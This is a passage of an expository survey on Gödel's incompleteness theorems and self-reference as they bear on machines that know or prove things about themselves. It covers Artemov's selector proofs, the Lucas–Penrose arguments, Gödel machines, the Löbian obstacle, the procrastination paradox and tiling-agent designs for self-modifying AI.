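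The usual consistency statement replaces the series with a single sentence about all x. Artemov points out that in unintended models of PA, x also ranges over infinitely large "numbers". If PA is consistent, the sentence is false in some of these models, but only because an infinite number satisfies the formula for "codes a proof of 0 = 1". That number doesn't code an actual proof, because actual proofs are finite. He concludes that the sentence is stronger than consistency, so PA's inability to prove it doesn't show that PA can't prove consistency.

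If PA is consistent, it proves every statement in the series. Artemov also requires a program s and a single proof in PA that, for every x, s(x) is a proof of "x does not code a proof of 0 = 1". He calls this a selector proof. His program takes a derivation, finds its most complex formula, and writes out a definition of truth for formulas up to that complexity. It then proves, line by line, that every formula in the derivation is true. Since 0 = 1 is not true, it can't be the last line. The program needs stronger parts of PA for more complex derivations. If one finite part were enough for all of them, PA would prove the usual consistency statement.

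Critics object that this is not what anyone means by proving consistency. The unintended models show that PA's axioms also fit structures other than the ordinary numbers, but they don't change what the usual consistency sentence means. It is about the ordinary numbers, and for them it means exactly that no proof of 0 = 1 exists. Artemov's proof instead establishes that certain other proofs exist. To get from "for every x, there is a proof that x is not a contradiction" to "no x is a contradiction", PA would have to prove in general that whatever it proves is true, which it can't do. Heck makes a related objection in *Provability of Consistency* (2019), a message to a mailing list for logicians. The argument needs a different definition of truth for each level of complexity, and PA has no single definition that covers them all. In Heck's view, Artemov therefore provides only a pattern for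 making proofs.

A selector proof can also be too easy to find, as Heck showed in a later message that Artemov quotes in *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"* (2019). For any theory T with a little arithmetic, a weak part of PA proves that T proves each statement in its own series, even if T is PA with 0 = 1 as an extra axiom. The two-case argument that works for PA works for any such T, because an inconsistent theory proves everything. Artemov replied that this wasn't his proposal. His 2026 paper rules out such proofs by requiring the program to come from a genuine mathematical argument that the derivation can't end in 0 = 1. *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* (Grobner, 2026) draws the same distinction and extends the approach to ZF. Its program picks out the finitely many axioms that a derivation uses and then relies on a proof in ZF that those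 axioms are consistent.

Gadsby's *Properties of Selector Proofs* (2025) shows that without this informal requirement, a theory T has a selector proof of the consistency of a theory W exactly when T proves "if T is consistent, then W is consistent". If both theories are PA, this becomes "if PA is consistent, then PA is consistent", which is trivially true, as it would be for any other theory. The condition does exclude some cases when W is stronger than T. For example, PA has no selector proof that PA plus its own consistency statement is consistent. Artemov answers that the usual approach also relies on informal judgement, because logicians reject Rosser's provable sentence on the grounds that it doesn't really express consistency. This is a fair reply, but it means accepting that the formal part of a selector proof can't distinguish a consistent theory from an inconsistent one.

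Artemov and Gadsby both note that selector proofs also exist for Goodstein's theorem. By the same standard, PA would prove that theorem too, though it is the best-known example of a natural statement PA can't prove. It seems better to say that PA establishes something real and interesting about each case, and that it proves a theorem only when it proves the general sentence.

Artemov believes his result removes a supposed logical barrier to AI systems that verify themselves. But he stresses that selector proofs add no new theorems to PA, so a machine that reasons in PA can draw the same conclusions as before. It still can't prove the general sentence it would need before relying on derivations that don't exist yet.

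### Knowing one's code or knowing one's truthfulness

In the 1980s the logician William Reinhardt studied what a machine can know, rather than what a theory can prove. Knowing is more than proving because only truths can be known. Let Kφ mean "the machine knows φ". The idealised machine knows the axioms of PA and everything that follows from what it knows. It is truthful if Kφ → φ for every φ. It knows its own code if, for some particular program e, it knows that it knows exactly the sentences that e lists.

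No truthful machine can know both its exact code and its own truthfulness. Suppose one did. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence G for which the machine knows each of these lines:

1. G ↔ e does not list G, by arithmetic.
2. KG ↔ e lists G, because it knows its code.
3. KG → G, because it knows that it is truthful.
4. ¬KG. If KG, then G by line 3, so e does not list G by line 1, so ¬KG by line 2.
5. G, because e does not list G by lines 2 and 4, and G then follows from line 1.

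The machine knows line 5, so KG is true. It also knows line 4, and whatever it knows is true, so KG is false.

The argument uses both kinds of self-knowledge, in lines 2 and 3. Reinhardt conjectured that a truthful machine could still know that it was truthful if it knew only that it was *some* machine. Timothy Carlson proved this in 2000. His machine knows that some program lists what it knows, but not which one. If someone handed it a printout of its own code, it could read and run the program, but it could never know that the program was its own. The proof required a careful analysis of ordinals. *The Rule of Global Necessitation* (2012) attributes the difficulty of the proof to the machine's knowledge of its own truthfulness, which is much harder to accommodate than knowledge of its code.

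*A machine that knows its own code* (Alexander, 2013) makes the opposite exchange. For each number n, let Σ(n) be a theory with the axioms of PA, the usual principles of knowledge other than truthfulness, and the claim "I know exactly what program n lists". Σ(n) also states that the machine knows each of these axioms. Given n, a computer can work out a program that lists everything that follows from Σ(n). By Kleene's recursion theorem, there is therefore an n for which program n lists exactly the consequences of Σ(n). Let the machine know exactly those consequences.

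The machine's claim about its code is now true, and its other axioms are too, so everything that follows from them is true. The machine is therefore truthful and knows exactly which program it is, but it doesn't know that it is truthful, and the argument above shows that it can't.

So a machine can have a complete and accurate description of itself and never be wrong. To merge two conflicting goals, an AI needs to know how it is built, as Alexander's machine does. If it also had to know that all its conclusions are true, it would have to give up some of its knowledge of how it is built. Both machines are much more idealised than any real AI, which doesn't know all the consequences of its beliefs and has some false ones.

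Alexander also describes groups of machines arranged in an order. If every sequence of lower and lower machines eventually ends, then every machine can know the exact code of all the machines, including itself, and also know that all the machines below it are truthful. If some sequence descends forever, this is impossible for machines that know some basic facts about ordinals.

### Whether human minds escape

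According to *The Code of Mathematics* (2018), Gödel argued that either the human mind infinitely surpasses every machine or there are truths of arithmetic that no one could ever establish. Some philosophers have gone further and concluded from his theorems that people can do something no machine can.

The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas went further in 1961. Suppose someone claims that my mathematical ability equals that of some formal system F. If F is consistent, it can't prove its Gödel sentence. But I can see that the sentence is true, so I can do something F can't, and I am not F. Since this works for any F, Lucas concluded that no machine is an adequate model of the mind. The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in two books, in 1989 and 1994.

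The problem is the step where I "see" that the Gödel sentence is true. Gödel showed that the sentence is true *if F is consistent*, and F can prove that conditional too. I can establish something F can't only if I know that F is consistent. Most people are confident that PA is consistent, but we can build the same confidence into a machine by adding the soundness schema for PA to its axioms.

Lucas's argument requires F to capture everything I could ever establish in mathematics. Paul Benacerraf pointed out in 1967, as Solomon Feferman did later, that nobody knows what that system is or whether it is consistent. It might be a program as complicated as a brain. Someone might read all of it without recognizing their own reasoning, let alone knowing that it was consistent. Benacerraf concluded that Gödel's theorems show at most that if I am a machine, I can't know which one.

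Carlson's machine knows that it is a machine and that everything it knows is true, and it is right on both counts. So even if people could know that their mathematical reasoning was sound, it wouldn't follow that they are not machines.

People also have blind spots. In 1962 the philosopher C. H. Whiteley offered the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone else can see that it is true and say so, but if Lucas asserts it, he contradicts himself. It would be odd to conclude from this that Lucas's mind is inferior to everyone else's.

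Penrose responded that mathematicians understand their own methods. According to *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020), he thought these methods ought to be knowable because mathematicians aren't blindly following an unfathomably complex algorithm. He concluded that mathematicians don't find truths by any procedure they could know to be sound. Even if he is right, they could be using a procedure that they can't know to be sound. His claim that no unfathomable algorithm is at work is what Benacerraf and Feferman doubted, and we have no insight into how most of our thinking works.

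Penrose's 1994 book also contains a subtler argument, which doesn't require anyone to inspect F. Suppose that I am F, and let F′ be F with the added assumption "I am F". I believe my reasoning is sound, so on this assumption F′ is also sound, and its Gödel sentence is true but not provable in F′. But I have derived that sentence from the assumption that I am F, and F′ should be able to do the same. Penrose concludes from this contradiction that I am not F.

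The weak point here is the premise that my reasoning is sound. That premise has to cover everything I accept, including statements about what is true, and Tarski's theorem shows how easily a general notion of truth leads to contradictions. *Incompleteness for stably computable formal systems* (2022) reports that several authors, in particular the philosopher Peter Koellner, think the argument has logical problems that probably can't be solved, even if we grant that mathematicians are sound. We can also reject the assumption that they are sound, since mathematicians do publish mistakes. Alan Turing thought the obvious way to reconcile machine intelligence with Gödel's theorems was to stop expecting intelligent reasoners to be consistent.

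## An agent that must prove a rewrite of itself is safe

The machines in the previous section have knowledge of themselves but never act on it. In *Gödel Machines* (2003), the German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber describes his design for one that does. It can rewrite any part of its own software, including the part that decides on rewrites, but makes a change only after proving that the change is worth making.

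### How a Gödel machine changes itself

The machine starts with two programs that run side by side. One interacts with the outside world and can be any learning algorithm, even a poor one. The other searches for proofs. Its axioms describe the hardware, the ways the environment might respond, the inputs that count as reward, and the machine's own initial software. The axioms can describe the software that contains them without circularity, just as a program can print its own text. Another axiom states the goal, such as maximising the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's lifetime.

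The search runs programs that write proofs, giving shorter programs more time, rather than going through all proofs in order of length, because a short program can sometimes produce a very long proof. These programs can extend a proof only by adding an axiom, applying a rule of inference, or recording what some part of the memory currently contains. Recording is difficult because reading the memory is itself a computation that changes the memory. For instance, the pointer to the next instruction changes many times while a program tries to read it. The machine can sometimes deduce such a value from its code, but Schmidhuber notes that it may have no way to find out other values.

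The search is for a *target theorem* about some candidate program:

u(switch to the candidate at time t) > u(keep the present software at time t).

Here u is the expected utility, and t is slightly in the future because checking takes time. Once the machine has proved such a theorem, it hands control to the candidate, which may overwrite everything, including the proof searcher. The machine only has to prove which utility is larger, without calculating either. It may be easy to prove, for example, that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth the time it takes to install the faster version. The machine can replace its utility function too, but only if it proves that the replacement is better according to the present one.

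Keeping the present software includes continuing the search, so switching to a candidate now has to be better than waiting for a possible better one. Schmidhuber concludes that every change the machine makes is the best available, given its axioms and resources. He also argues that the machine needs no higher level to verify its checks. Since the utilities cover the rest of the machine's life, a proof that one change is good accounts for all the later changes it leads to.

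A Gödel machine's main limitation, which Schmidhuber acknowledges, is that even with unlimited computing power it must ignore any improvement that it can't prove to be one. For some environments and goals, it will never prove a target theorem. A realistic machine must also ignore improvements whose proofs are too long for it to find. Schmidhuber isn't troubled by this, because he thinks that humans couldn't do much without a proof either. But people often adopt improvements that they can't prove. For example, someone who trusts PA can reasonably add its soundness schema as new axioms, though PA can't prove that this is safe. *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (Hegelich, Prenkaj et al., 2026) similarly argues that the machine can replace its axioms only with what follows from them, so it never gets beyond what it could have deduced at the start.

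Schmidhuber's optimality theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, but it needs the machine's target theorems to be true. Consistency doesn't guarantee this, because a consistent theory can still prove false statements. For example, if PA is consistent, then so is PA with the extra axiom "PA is inconsistent", which is then false. We can assume the target theorems are true when we reason about the machine from outside, but the machine may have to establish their truth when it considers a new version of itself that will also act on proofs.

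### A suggester, a verifier and a fallback

In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (2014), Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California worked out what this involves in a simpler setting. They start from the idea that an agent should treat its future versions as an ordinary part of the world. Many formal models of AI assume that the agent will go on choosing well. Without that assumption, the agent has to convince itself that its future versions will behave well, but it can then compare a complete redesign, a small edit and no change in the same way as any other actions.

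Their agent makes one observation, o, and then takes one action, a. The action includes both what the agent does in the world, such as moving a robot arm, and what its code will be afterwards. EU(o, a) stands for the expected utility of taking action a after observing o. The agent has three parts:

- The *fallback* is a default action for each observation, f(o). It could be "do nothing".
- The *suggester* is a clever program that nobody has to trust. It proposes an action a, together with a proof in some formal theory T that EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, f(o)).
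- The *verifier* checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the agent takes action a. If it isn't, or if the suggester offers nothing, the agent takes the fallback action.

T could be ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory. The agent needs a definition of EU in the language of T, but it never has to calculate a value.

If what T proves is true, this agent always does at least as well as its fallback, because it takes another action only when T proves that action is at least as good. This holds even if the suggester is malicious.

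### The step that needs the soundness schema

Now suppose that the suggested action would create a successor of the same kind, with its own suggester, a fallback f′ and a theory T′. Let o′ be the successor's observation, π′(o′) the action it would then take, and EU′ the expected utility at that point. The agent would like to approve the successor with the argument that we have just used for the agent itself. To do so, it has to prove each of these lines in T:

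1. EU(o, a) is the average of EU′(o′, π′(o′)) over all possible observations o′, weighted by their probabilities. This is an assumption about the environment.
2. The same average with f′(o′) in place of π′(o′) is at least EU(o, f(o)). This is the assumption that the new fallback is no worse than the old one.
3. For every o′, either π′(o′) is the fallback action f′(o′), or T′ proves that π′(o′) is at least as good as f′(o′). The agent can see this from the successor's code.
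4. For every o′, if T′ proves that π′(o′) is at least as good as f′(o′), then it is. **This is the step that needs the soundness schema for T′.**
5. For every o′, EU′(o′, π′(o′)) ≥ EU′(o′, f′(o′)), by lines 3 and 4.
6. EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, f(o)), by lines 1, 2 and 5.

Line 6 is what the verifier requires. (In the full version, the first two lines also include a term for the chance that the successor never gets to observe and act as designed, perhaps because its hardware fails. The term is the same in both, so it makes no difference.)

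The first three lines are about the environment and the successor's code, which the agent may know perfectly. Line 4 is about whether proofs in T′ lead to true conclusions. The natural choice for T′ is T, the agent's own theory. The agent can't tell in advance which action the successor will take, so it needs line 4 for every possible action. By Löb's theorem, T proves "if T proves φ, then φ" only when T already proves φ. T would therefore have to prove that *every* possible action is at least as good as the new fallback. Fallenstein and Soares point out that this would make the new fallback the worst possible policy.

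If we give the agent line 4 as an axiom, by adding to ZFC a soundness schema that also covers proofs using the new axioms, the resulting theory is inconsistent, as it was when we tried this with PA. The verifier will then pass any action, however harmful, if the suggester finds a proof that uses the inconsistency.

If we use plain ZFC instead, which nearly everyone believes to be consistent, line 4 isn't available and the argument fails, even for rewrites that are obviously harmless. Suppose the successor would be the same agent with a faster sorting routine. The agent could prove that the new routine sorts correctly, but it couldn't use this argument to show that the successor would do at least as well as the fallback, because the successor will act on proofs in ZFC. The same is true of an exact copy. The agent could avoid line 4 by working out exactly what the successor would do in every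 situation and checking each choice, but then it would already have done all of the successor's thinking.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, described the same difficulty for an agent that must approve a very similar successor, which must approve another, and so on indefinitely. They called it the Löbian obstacle. An agent that acts on proofs can't approve a successor that relies on the same formal theory, because the theory can't prove its own soundness schema. That theory may be able to prove the schema for a weaker theory, but then each successor can prove less than the one before. The next section considers better ways around the obstacle.

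### The button that nobody presses

The schema has a second problem, which is easier to see without any logic. Suppose an agent wants a certain button to get pressed and doesn't care when. At each step it can either press the button or wait. If it waits, it will be in exactly the same situation at the next step, with exactly the same code. It reasons like this:

1. Suppose I wait. At the next step, I will either press the button or wait again.
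2. If I press it then, the button gets pressed.
3. If I wait again, it will be because I have found a proof that the button will get pressed anyway.
4. What I prove is true, so in that case too the button gets pressed.
5. Either way, the button gets pressed. So waiting is as good as pressing, and I may wait.

The agent waits. At the next step it reasons the same way and waits again, so it never presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox.

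Only step 4 is wrong. The agent would wait only if it had such a proof, but each proof relies on the next one being right, and no agent in this endless series presses the button. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* compares this to an induction without a base case. If there were a last agent, it would have no successor to rely on, so it would press the button, and the agent before it could correctly predict this.

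The paradox fits the suggester–verifier design exactly. Let the fallback be to press, which is worth 1. Waiting is worth whatever the next agent's choice is worth. To get permission to wait, the suggester has to prove that waiting is worth at least 1, which means proving this statement:

W: if I wait, the button will eventually get pressed.

Step 4 is then "if T proves W, then W", which is an instance of the soundness schema. If T includes its own soundness schema, the five steps above become a valid proof in T, so the verifier accepts the proof and the agent waits forever.

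Now let T be ZFC. Step 4 isn't available, so this proof fails. Suppose the suggester found a different proof of W. The agent would then wait, and since its code and its situation never change, it would wait at every step. ZFC can prove this too, by following the finite calculation that leads the agent to wait. ZFC would then prove both W and that the button never gets pressed, so it would be inconsistent. Therefore, if ZFC is consistent, the suggester never offers a valid proof of W, and the agent uses its fallback and presses the button.

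The agent presses the button for the same reason that it can't rewrite itself. In both cases it refuses to rely on what its successor will prove, so it takes the fallback action. This is a drawback when the successor would have been an improvement, but here the fallback is what we want. Fallenstein and Soares describe the Löbian obstacle as ZFC's way of solving the procrastination paradox, and they warn that any method of overcoming the obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

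W is true here, and ZFC can prove it if the suggester always finishes its search. The proof consists of running the suggester, seeing that it offers no valid proof of W, and concluding that the next agent will press. This suggester can't offer that proof, because one step of the proof is that the suggester offers no valid proof of W. A different program that isn't part of the agent could find it easily.

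### Why Gödel machines meet the same obstacle

A Gödel machine is almost a special case of the suggester–verifier design. Its proof searcher is the suggester, and its fallback is to leave itself unchanged. This means handing over to another agent with the same design and fallback, and so on without end. Fallenstein and Soares give two reasons why such a machine will struggle to prove its target theorems.

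The first reason is that a Gödel machine can't prove that its own theory is consistent. If the new version is also a Gödel machine and uses the same theory, the present machine can't prove that the new version's conclusions will be true. The present machine could accept only new versions with weaker theories.

The second reason is that the machine can't prove that staying the same would be worse than making a particular change, as the target theorem requires. It can't rule out that its own theory is inconsistent. If the theory were inconsistent, the unchanged machine might later accept any proposal that came with a proof using the inconsistency, and this proposal might happen to be the best possible one.

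The second argument seems too sweeping as it stands, because Schmidhuber gives an example to which it doesn't apply. In his example, the best thing to do is to press a lever repeatedly, but the machine starts with a long set-up phase during which it earns nothing. Every moment of delay loses reward that the machine can't make up later, even by luck. It can therefore prove that switching now to a program that just presses the lever is better than anything the unchanged machine could do. It also doesn't have to trust the new program's proofs, because that program doesn't need any.

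Schmidhuber also allows a relaxed version of the target theorem, with ≥ in place of >, under which the machine may make any change it can prove does no harm. If it can show that a new version would make exactly the same choices as the old one, it can prove the two equally good without assuming that either is reliable. It should therefore be able to do some tidying of its own code.

The obstacle remains in the cases that matter most for self-improvement, where the new version is valuable because it will find and use proofs that the present one hasn't found. Schmidhuber's theorem, and his argument that a proof of one change covers the later ones as well, are consistent with this because both are about what follows *if* the machine proves a target theorem. Fallenstein and Soares show why a proof that covers all those later changes is so hard to find.

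### Agents that don't wait for proofs

One objection is that real AI systems don't act on proofs. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, by Wang, Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues, describes coding agents that edit their own code and decide which edits to build on largely by their scores on programming benchmarks. Wang and colleagues object that a high score doesn't necessarily mean an agent's further edits will be good. But their own design, which they offer as an approximation of the Gödel machine, also relies on estimates.

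Fallenstein accepted part of the objection in an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems*, agreeing that no realistic AI will be able to prove that its actions lead to good outcomes. But she thought proof would still be important for an AI's reasoning about its own code. To have a 99% chance of keeping its goals through a billion rewrites, an AI needs an average failure rate of no more than about one in 100 billion per rewrite. Testing can't give that much confidence, especially about how a rewrite will behave once the AI is far more powerful than any test could simulate. A proof about how the code runs on ideal hardware might, and the AI could then use probabilities to account for hardware faults, such as a cosmic ray hitting a transistor.

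The AI researcher Paul Christiano doubts the figure of a billion changes. In *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, he points out that ten improvements of 30% each already make a system more than 13 times as efficient, after which the earlier design work is obsolete. He thinks we should consider tens of changes at most. With fifty changes, keeping the overall risk to 1% means keeping the risk of each to about one in 5,000. That is still demanding, but much closer to what engineers can achieve with testing. An old version could also monitor its successor at work before handing over control.

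Christiano's deeper objection is that self-trust doesn't have to come from axioms. People trust their own judgement as far as they do because they have seen how often it turns out right. Instead of proving line 4, an agent could evaluate a possible successor the way it evaluates anything else, by estimating how well things would go if the successor existed. If the agent is good at estimating and the successor shares its goals, the agent will usually find that the successor is worth having.

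This is a good answer to the Löbian obstacle, but Fallenstein and Soares argue that the button example doesn't depend on proofs, only on the agent trusting its successor's reasoning enough. The Alignment Forum post supports this by reconstructing the example with probabilities. Its agents consult an idealised oracle that can give probabilities even for the behaviour of programs that consult it. Each agent must press the button if the oracle gives a probability below 1 that a later agent will press it, and otherwise may press or wait. If the oracle gave a probability below 1 that agent 5 or a later agent presses, it would also have to give a probability below 1 that agent 6 or a later agent presses. But then agent 5 must press, so the first probability should have been 1. The oracle must therefore give probability 1 at every step that a later agent will press, which allows every agent to wait.

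In both versions, the agent waits only if it is completely certain that its successors will press. If it thought there was a 99.9% chance that they would, waiting would be worth 0.999 and pressing would be worth 1, so it would press. It would also press if it cared even slightly about getting the job done sooner. The example also requires an endless future, and several commenters on the post doubted that an agent's mistakes in such a setting matter much. One reply was that people see at once that the agent should press, so a theory of reasoning that allows it to wait forever is missing something that people understand.

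The example is therefore a strong objection to building complete self-trust into an agent, and a weaker one to the limited trust that Christiano has in mind. But limited trust can fail in the same way if waiting brings some benefit. Suppose pressing tomorrow is worth 1% more than pressing today, and the agent is 99.5% sure that its successor will press tomorrow. Waiting is then worth about 1.005 times as much as pressing today, so the agent waits. If its successor faces the same choice and makes the same estimate, it waits too, and the 99.5% estimate was badly wrong. A good estimator would notice that its successor will reason just as it does, but to use this fact it would have to predict the outcome of reasoning it has not yet finished.

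## Agents that can trust successors as strong as themselves

In a 2013 paper, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described the Löbian obstacle and tried several ways around it. They wanted an agent design that *tiles*, meaning that its decision rule approves an endless series of successors of the same design, just as identical tiles can cover a floor of any size.

In the simplest version, the agents have a goal that they either reach or miss, and they take an action only if they can prove that it leads to the goal. Before such an agent hands over to a successor that works the same way, it has to prove that whatever the successor's theory proves about the goal is true. So the search for tiling agents became a search for theories that let each agent prove this about its successor's theory.

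### A ladder that runs out

The obvious solution is to give each successor a weaker theory. We can use the ladder T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on, starting from PA. Each step uses the stronger schema, which begins "for every x", because the agent has to cover every situation its successor might face. An agent that reasons in T₇ can prove that T₆ is sound, so it can approve a successor that reasons in T₆, which can approve one that reasons in T₅, and so on. After seven rewrites the agent reasons in PA and can no longer prove some theorems it could prove at the start, including Goodstein's theorem.

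An agent can lengthen this chain. PA proves the soundness schema for each PAₙ, its fragment with limited induction, so an agent that has reached PA can continue from PAₙ for some very large n, at least for simple goals. An agent could also start at T_ω, which lets it choose any finite level at its first rewrite. But every step still leads to a lower ordinal, so the chain always ends.

Even if Christiano is right that an AI needs only tens of major rewrites, the rungs could run out quickly, because in Fallenstein and Soares's design each agent takes a single action and leaves the next one to a successor. Handing over to an exact copy also uses up a rung, so an agent that starts fifty rungs up could rely on its own later proofs for only about fifty actions, even if it never changed its code.

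### Going down forever

The ladder of theories eventually runs out, but *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* (Fallenstein, 2013), which reports joint work with Christiano, describes a sequence that never ends. All its theories contain PA, and everything they prove is true.

Here is one way to build such a sequence. Let C(0) be the trivial statement 0 = 0, and let C(k + 1) be the statement that PA plus C(k) is consistent. Let m be the smallest number that codes a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. Nearly everyone thinks there is no such number. Now let Fₙ be PA plus this axiom:

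if m exists, then C(m − n).

(If n is larger than m, read m − n as 0.) If ZFC is consistent, m doesn't exist, so the axiom is true by default and Fₙ is sound. Fₙ can also prove that Fₙ₊₁ is consistent, by considering two cases:

1. Suppose m doesn't exist. Then ZFC is consistent. ZFC proves C(k) for every k, so it proves every axiom of Fₙ₊₁. A contradiction in Fₙ₊₁ would therefore give one in ZFC, so Fₙ₊₁ is consistent.
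2. Suppose m exists. Fₙ can check the numbers up to n one by one, so it proves that m is larger than n. Its own axiom then gives C(m − n), which states that PA plus C(m − n − 1) is consistent. PA can confirm the value of m by calculation, so PA plus C(m − n − 1) proves the axiom of Fₙ₊₁. So Fₙ₊₁ is consistent.

Each theory is weaker than the one before, but none is weaker than PA. Each step down subtracts one from a count that starts at m, and since m doesn't exist, the count never reaches zero.

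Consistency is much weaker than soundness, but it is enough for some important goals. One such goal is never destroying the world. We can state it as "at every time t, the world still exists", where a finite calculation shows whether the world exists at any given t. If Fₙ₊₁ proved this statement and it was false, the calculation for some particular time would show that the world no longer exists. Fₙ₊₁ contains PA, so it can reproduce any finite calculation and would prove that result too. It would then have proved two contradictory statements, which would make it inconsistent.

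An agent that reasons in Fₙ can follow this argument. It knows that Fₙ₊₁ is consistent, so it knows that any proof in Fₙ₊₁ that the world will survive is right, and it can approve a successor that acts on such proofs. The same holds for every Π₁ goal, that is, any goal of the form "at every time, this checkable property holds". The argument also works for a task with a fixed deadline, because a finite calculation can show whether the agent completes it in time.

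The argument fails for the goal "at some time, the button gets pressed". If this statement is false, no finite calculation can show that it is false, and a consistent theory can prove that a number with a given property exists when none does, as PA plus "PA is inconsistent" does. The agent therefore can't rely on a successor's proof that someone will press the button later, so it presses the button itself. The restriction to Π₁ goals prevents the procrastination paradox.

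### The waterfall

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper contains an earlier infinite sequence, Herreshoff's "waterfall", in which each theory vouches for *everything* that the next one proves. In one version, Hₙ is PA plus this schema:

if no number up to n codes a contradiction in ZFC, then Hₙ₊₁ is sound.

Here "Hₙ₊₁ is sound" stands for every instance of the soundness schema for Hₙ₊₁. For any particular n, PA can prove the condition by checking that case, so Hₙ proves the soundness schema for Hₙ₊₁.

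The definition looks circular, since each theory depends on the next, without end. Stiennon (2013), in *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined*, wrote up a proof, found by Will Sawin and Fallenstein, that exactly one sequence of theories fits such a definition. This uniqueness also explains the odd condition about ZFC. Without it, we could satisfy the definition by letting every Hₙ be the theory that asserts its own soundness, so the only solution would be a theory that is inconsistent by Löb's theorem.

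With the condition, the theories are consistent if ZFC is, but they aren't sound. An agent that reasons in Hₙ can rely on everything its successor proves in Hₙ₊₁, which is enough to produce the procrastination paradox. Every agent waits, so nobody ever presses the button, although all their theories prove that someone will.

These theories avoid contradiction because of unintended models of arithmetic, in which an infinitely large number can code a contradiction in ZFC. Around that number, the agents lose the assurance about their successors, and one of them presses the button. Every real agent has a finite number, so this never actually happens. But each Hₙ proves that an agent does press the button, and therefore that ZFC is inconsistent.

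No choice of condition gives a sound waterfall. In *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, Łełyk and Walsh (2025) discuss 2-consistent theories, which are theories that prove only true Σ₂ sentences. An example of a Σ₂ sentence is "from some time on, the lights stay off". No program can list an infinite sequence of sufficiently strong 2-consistent theories in which each proves that the next is 2-consistent, and a sound waterfall would be such a sequence. Łełyk and Walsh also study sequences too complex for a program to list, but an agent couldn't use those.

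So an infinite chain of sound theories can pass on trust about goals of the form "always", but not about goals of every form.

### A number that nobody knows

In the sequences so far, each successor uses a different theory. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also describe a design by Fallenstein, called parametric polymorphism, in which all the agents use the same one. The theory, which we can call P, is PA plus a new symbol κ for some whole number, with no information about which number it is. For every formula φ, it has the axiom

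if κ > 0 and P proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).

P refers to itself, which the recursion theorem allows. It avoids the obstacle from Löb's theorem because, when P proves a statement about κ, the axiom gives only the same statement about κ − 1, and only if κ isn't zero.

We can check from outside P that the axioms are true for every value of κ. If κ is 0, they require nothing. If they are true when κ is 5, then everything P proves is true when κ is 5, which is what the axioms require when κ is 6. The same step works for every number.

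Now let the goal be that the world stays safe for the next κ steps. Suppose the agent wants to hand over to an exact copy of itself. It can reason in P like this:

1. If κ is 0, there is nothing to show.
2. If κ is more than 0, my copy will act only if P proves that its action keeps the world safe for κ steps from then on.
3. By the axiom, the world will then be safe for κ − 1 steps from then on.
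4. The present step is safe too, which makes κ steps in all.

The agent can therefore approve its copy, the copy can approve another, and so on without end. P's theorems are true for every value of κ, so the world stays safe for any number of steps, though P can't prove this.

Under this approach, the agent can never prove that κ is more than 0. It doesn't expect its successors to be reliable after κ steps, and it approves them only because its goal ends there as well. This makes it a poor planner. Suppose it wants to maximise its total benefit over κ steps, and some action would lose a little benefit now but gain more after ten steps. The agent can't prove that the action is worthwhile, because κ might be three.

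If we add the axiom κ > 10, the agent can approve a successor with the axiom κ > 9 but not one with κ > 10, because it can only vouch for what its successor proves with κ − 1 in place of κ. Any definite assurance about κ therefore weakens by one step with each successor, as in the finite ladder, and only the part of the theory that gives no such assurance can be passed on indefinitely. Replacing the number κ with an ordinal allows somewhat more flexible goals, such as finishing a task by a deadline that the agent can set later, but it doesn't remove the limit altogether.

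In 2015 Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar implemented a related method in HOL4, a program that helps people write proofs and checks every step. Their paper *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* assumes that a certain extremely large infinite set exists, which makes it possible to build a model of HOL4's logic within the logic itself. Everything the logic proves is true in the model, and Fallenstein and Kumar found a way to ensure that a sentence means the same thing inside the model as outside. This gives a usable form of "if φ is provable, then φ". They extended this to *model polymorphism*, a technique for verifying programs that replace themselves, by assuming an infinite hierarchy of such sets.

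This brought the idea much closer to working software, since a machine can check the step that earlier papers worked out by hand. But the method still depends on the assumption about large sets, which HOL4's logic can't prove, and it is no use to someone who doubts that assumption.

### Proofs that will exist when they are needed

All these designs are attempts to establish in advance that later proofs will be right. *Working through a small tiling result* suggests proving only that later proofs will *exist*. Its example is a program that can be asked either whether it would like some chocolate or whether it accepts another program as its successor. We want the program to accept the chocolate, and every program in any chain of successors to do the same. We call a program *good* if this holds for every chain that starts from it.

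The natural design takes the chocolate and accepts any successor that its theory T proves to be good. But it doesn't accept a copy of itself, because of the Löbian obstacle. T would have to prove "if T proves that Y is good, then Y is good" for every program Y, including those that refuse chocolate.

The remedy is to require instead that a program be *acceptable*, meaning that it takes the chocolate and T proves that every successor it accepts is acceptable. (The definition refers to itself, but the diagonal lemma allows this because the self-reference occurs only inside "T proves".) Suppose our program takes the chocolate and accepts exactly the successors that T proves acceptable. Then the program is itself acceptable, because T proves that each successor it accepts is acceptable. T can prove this from the program's code, so the program accepts its copy.

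If T is sound, every program in the chain takes the chocolate. T can't prove this. It can only prove that every successor will come with its own proof. As with Goodstein's theorem, having a proof of each case is different from proving the general statement. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes a machine that may act only once it has proved the general statement, and calls the ability to get there from proofs of each case "reflectively coherent trust". The chocolate program doesn't take this step, and is allowed to act without it.

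That makes the method fragile. The program rejects a successor that accepts a proof that a proof exists, even though such a proof would be just as reliable if T is sound. Changing the goal can cause a worse problem. Suppose we call a program acceptable if it either presses a button or hands over to a successor that T proves acceptable. A program that always waits and hands over to its own copy is then acceptable exactly if T proves that it is acceptable. This is Henkin's sentence again, and by Löb's theorem T proves it. So the program passes the test without ever pressing the button. The method therefore suits goals that every agent in the chain can meet on its own, such as taking the chocolate, but it does not protect against procrastination.

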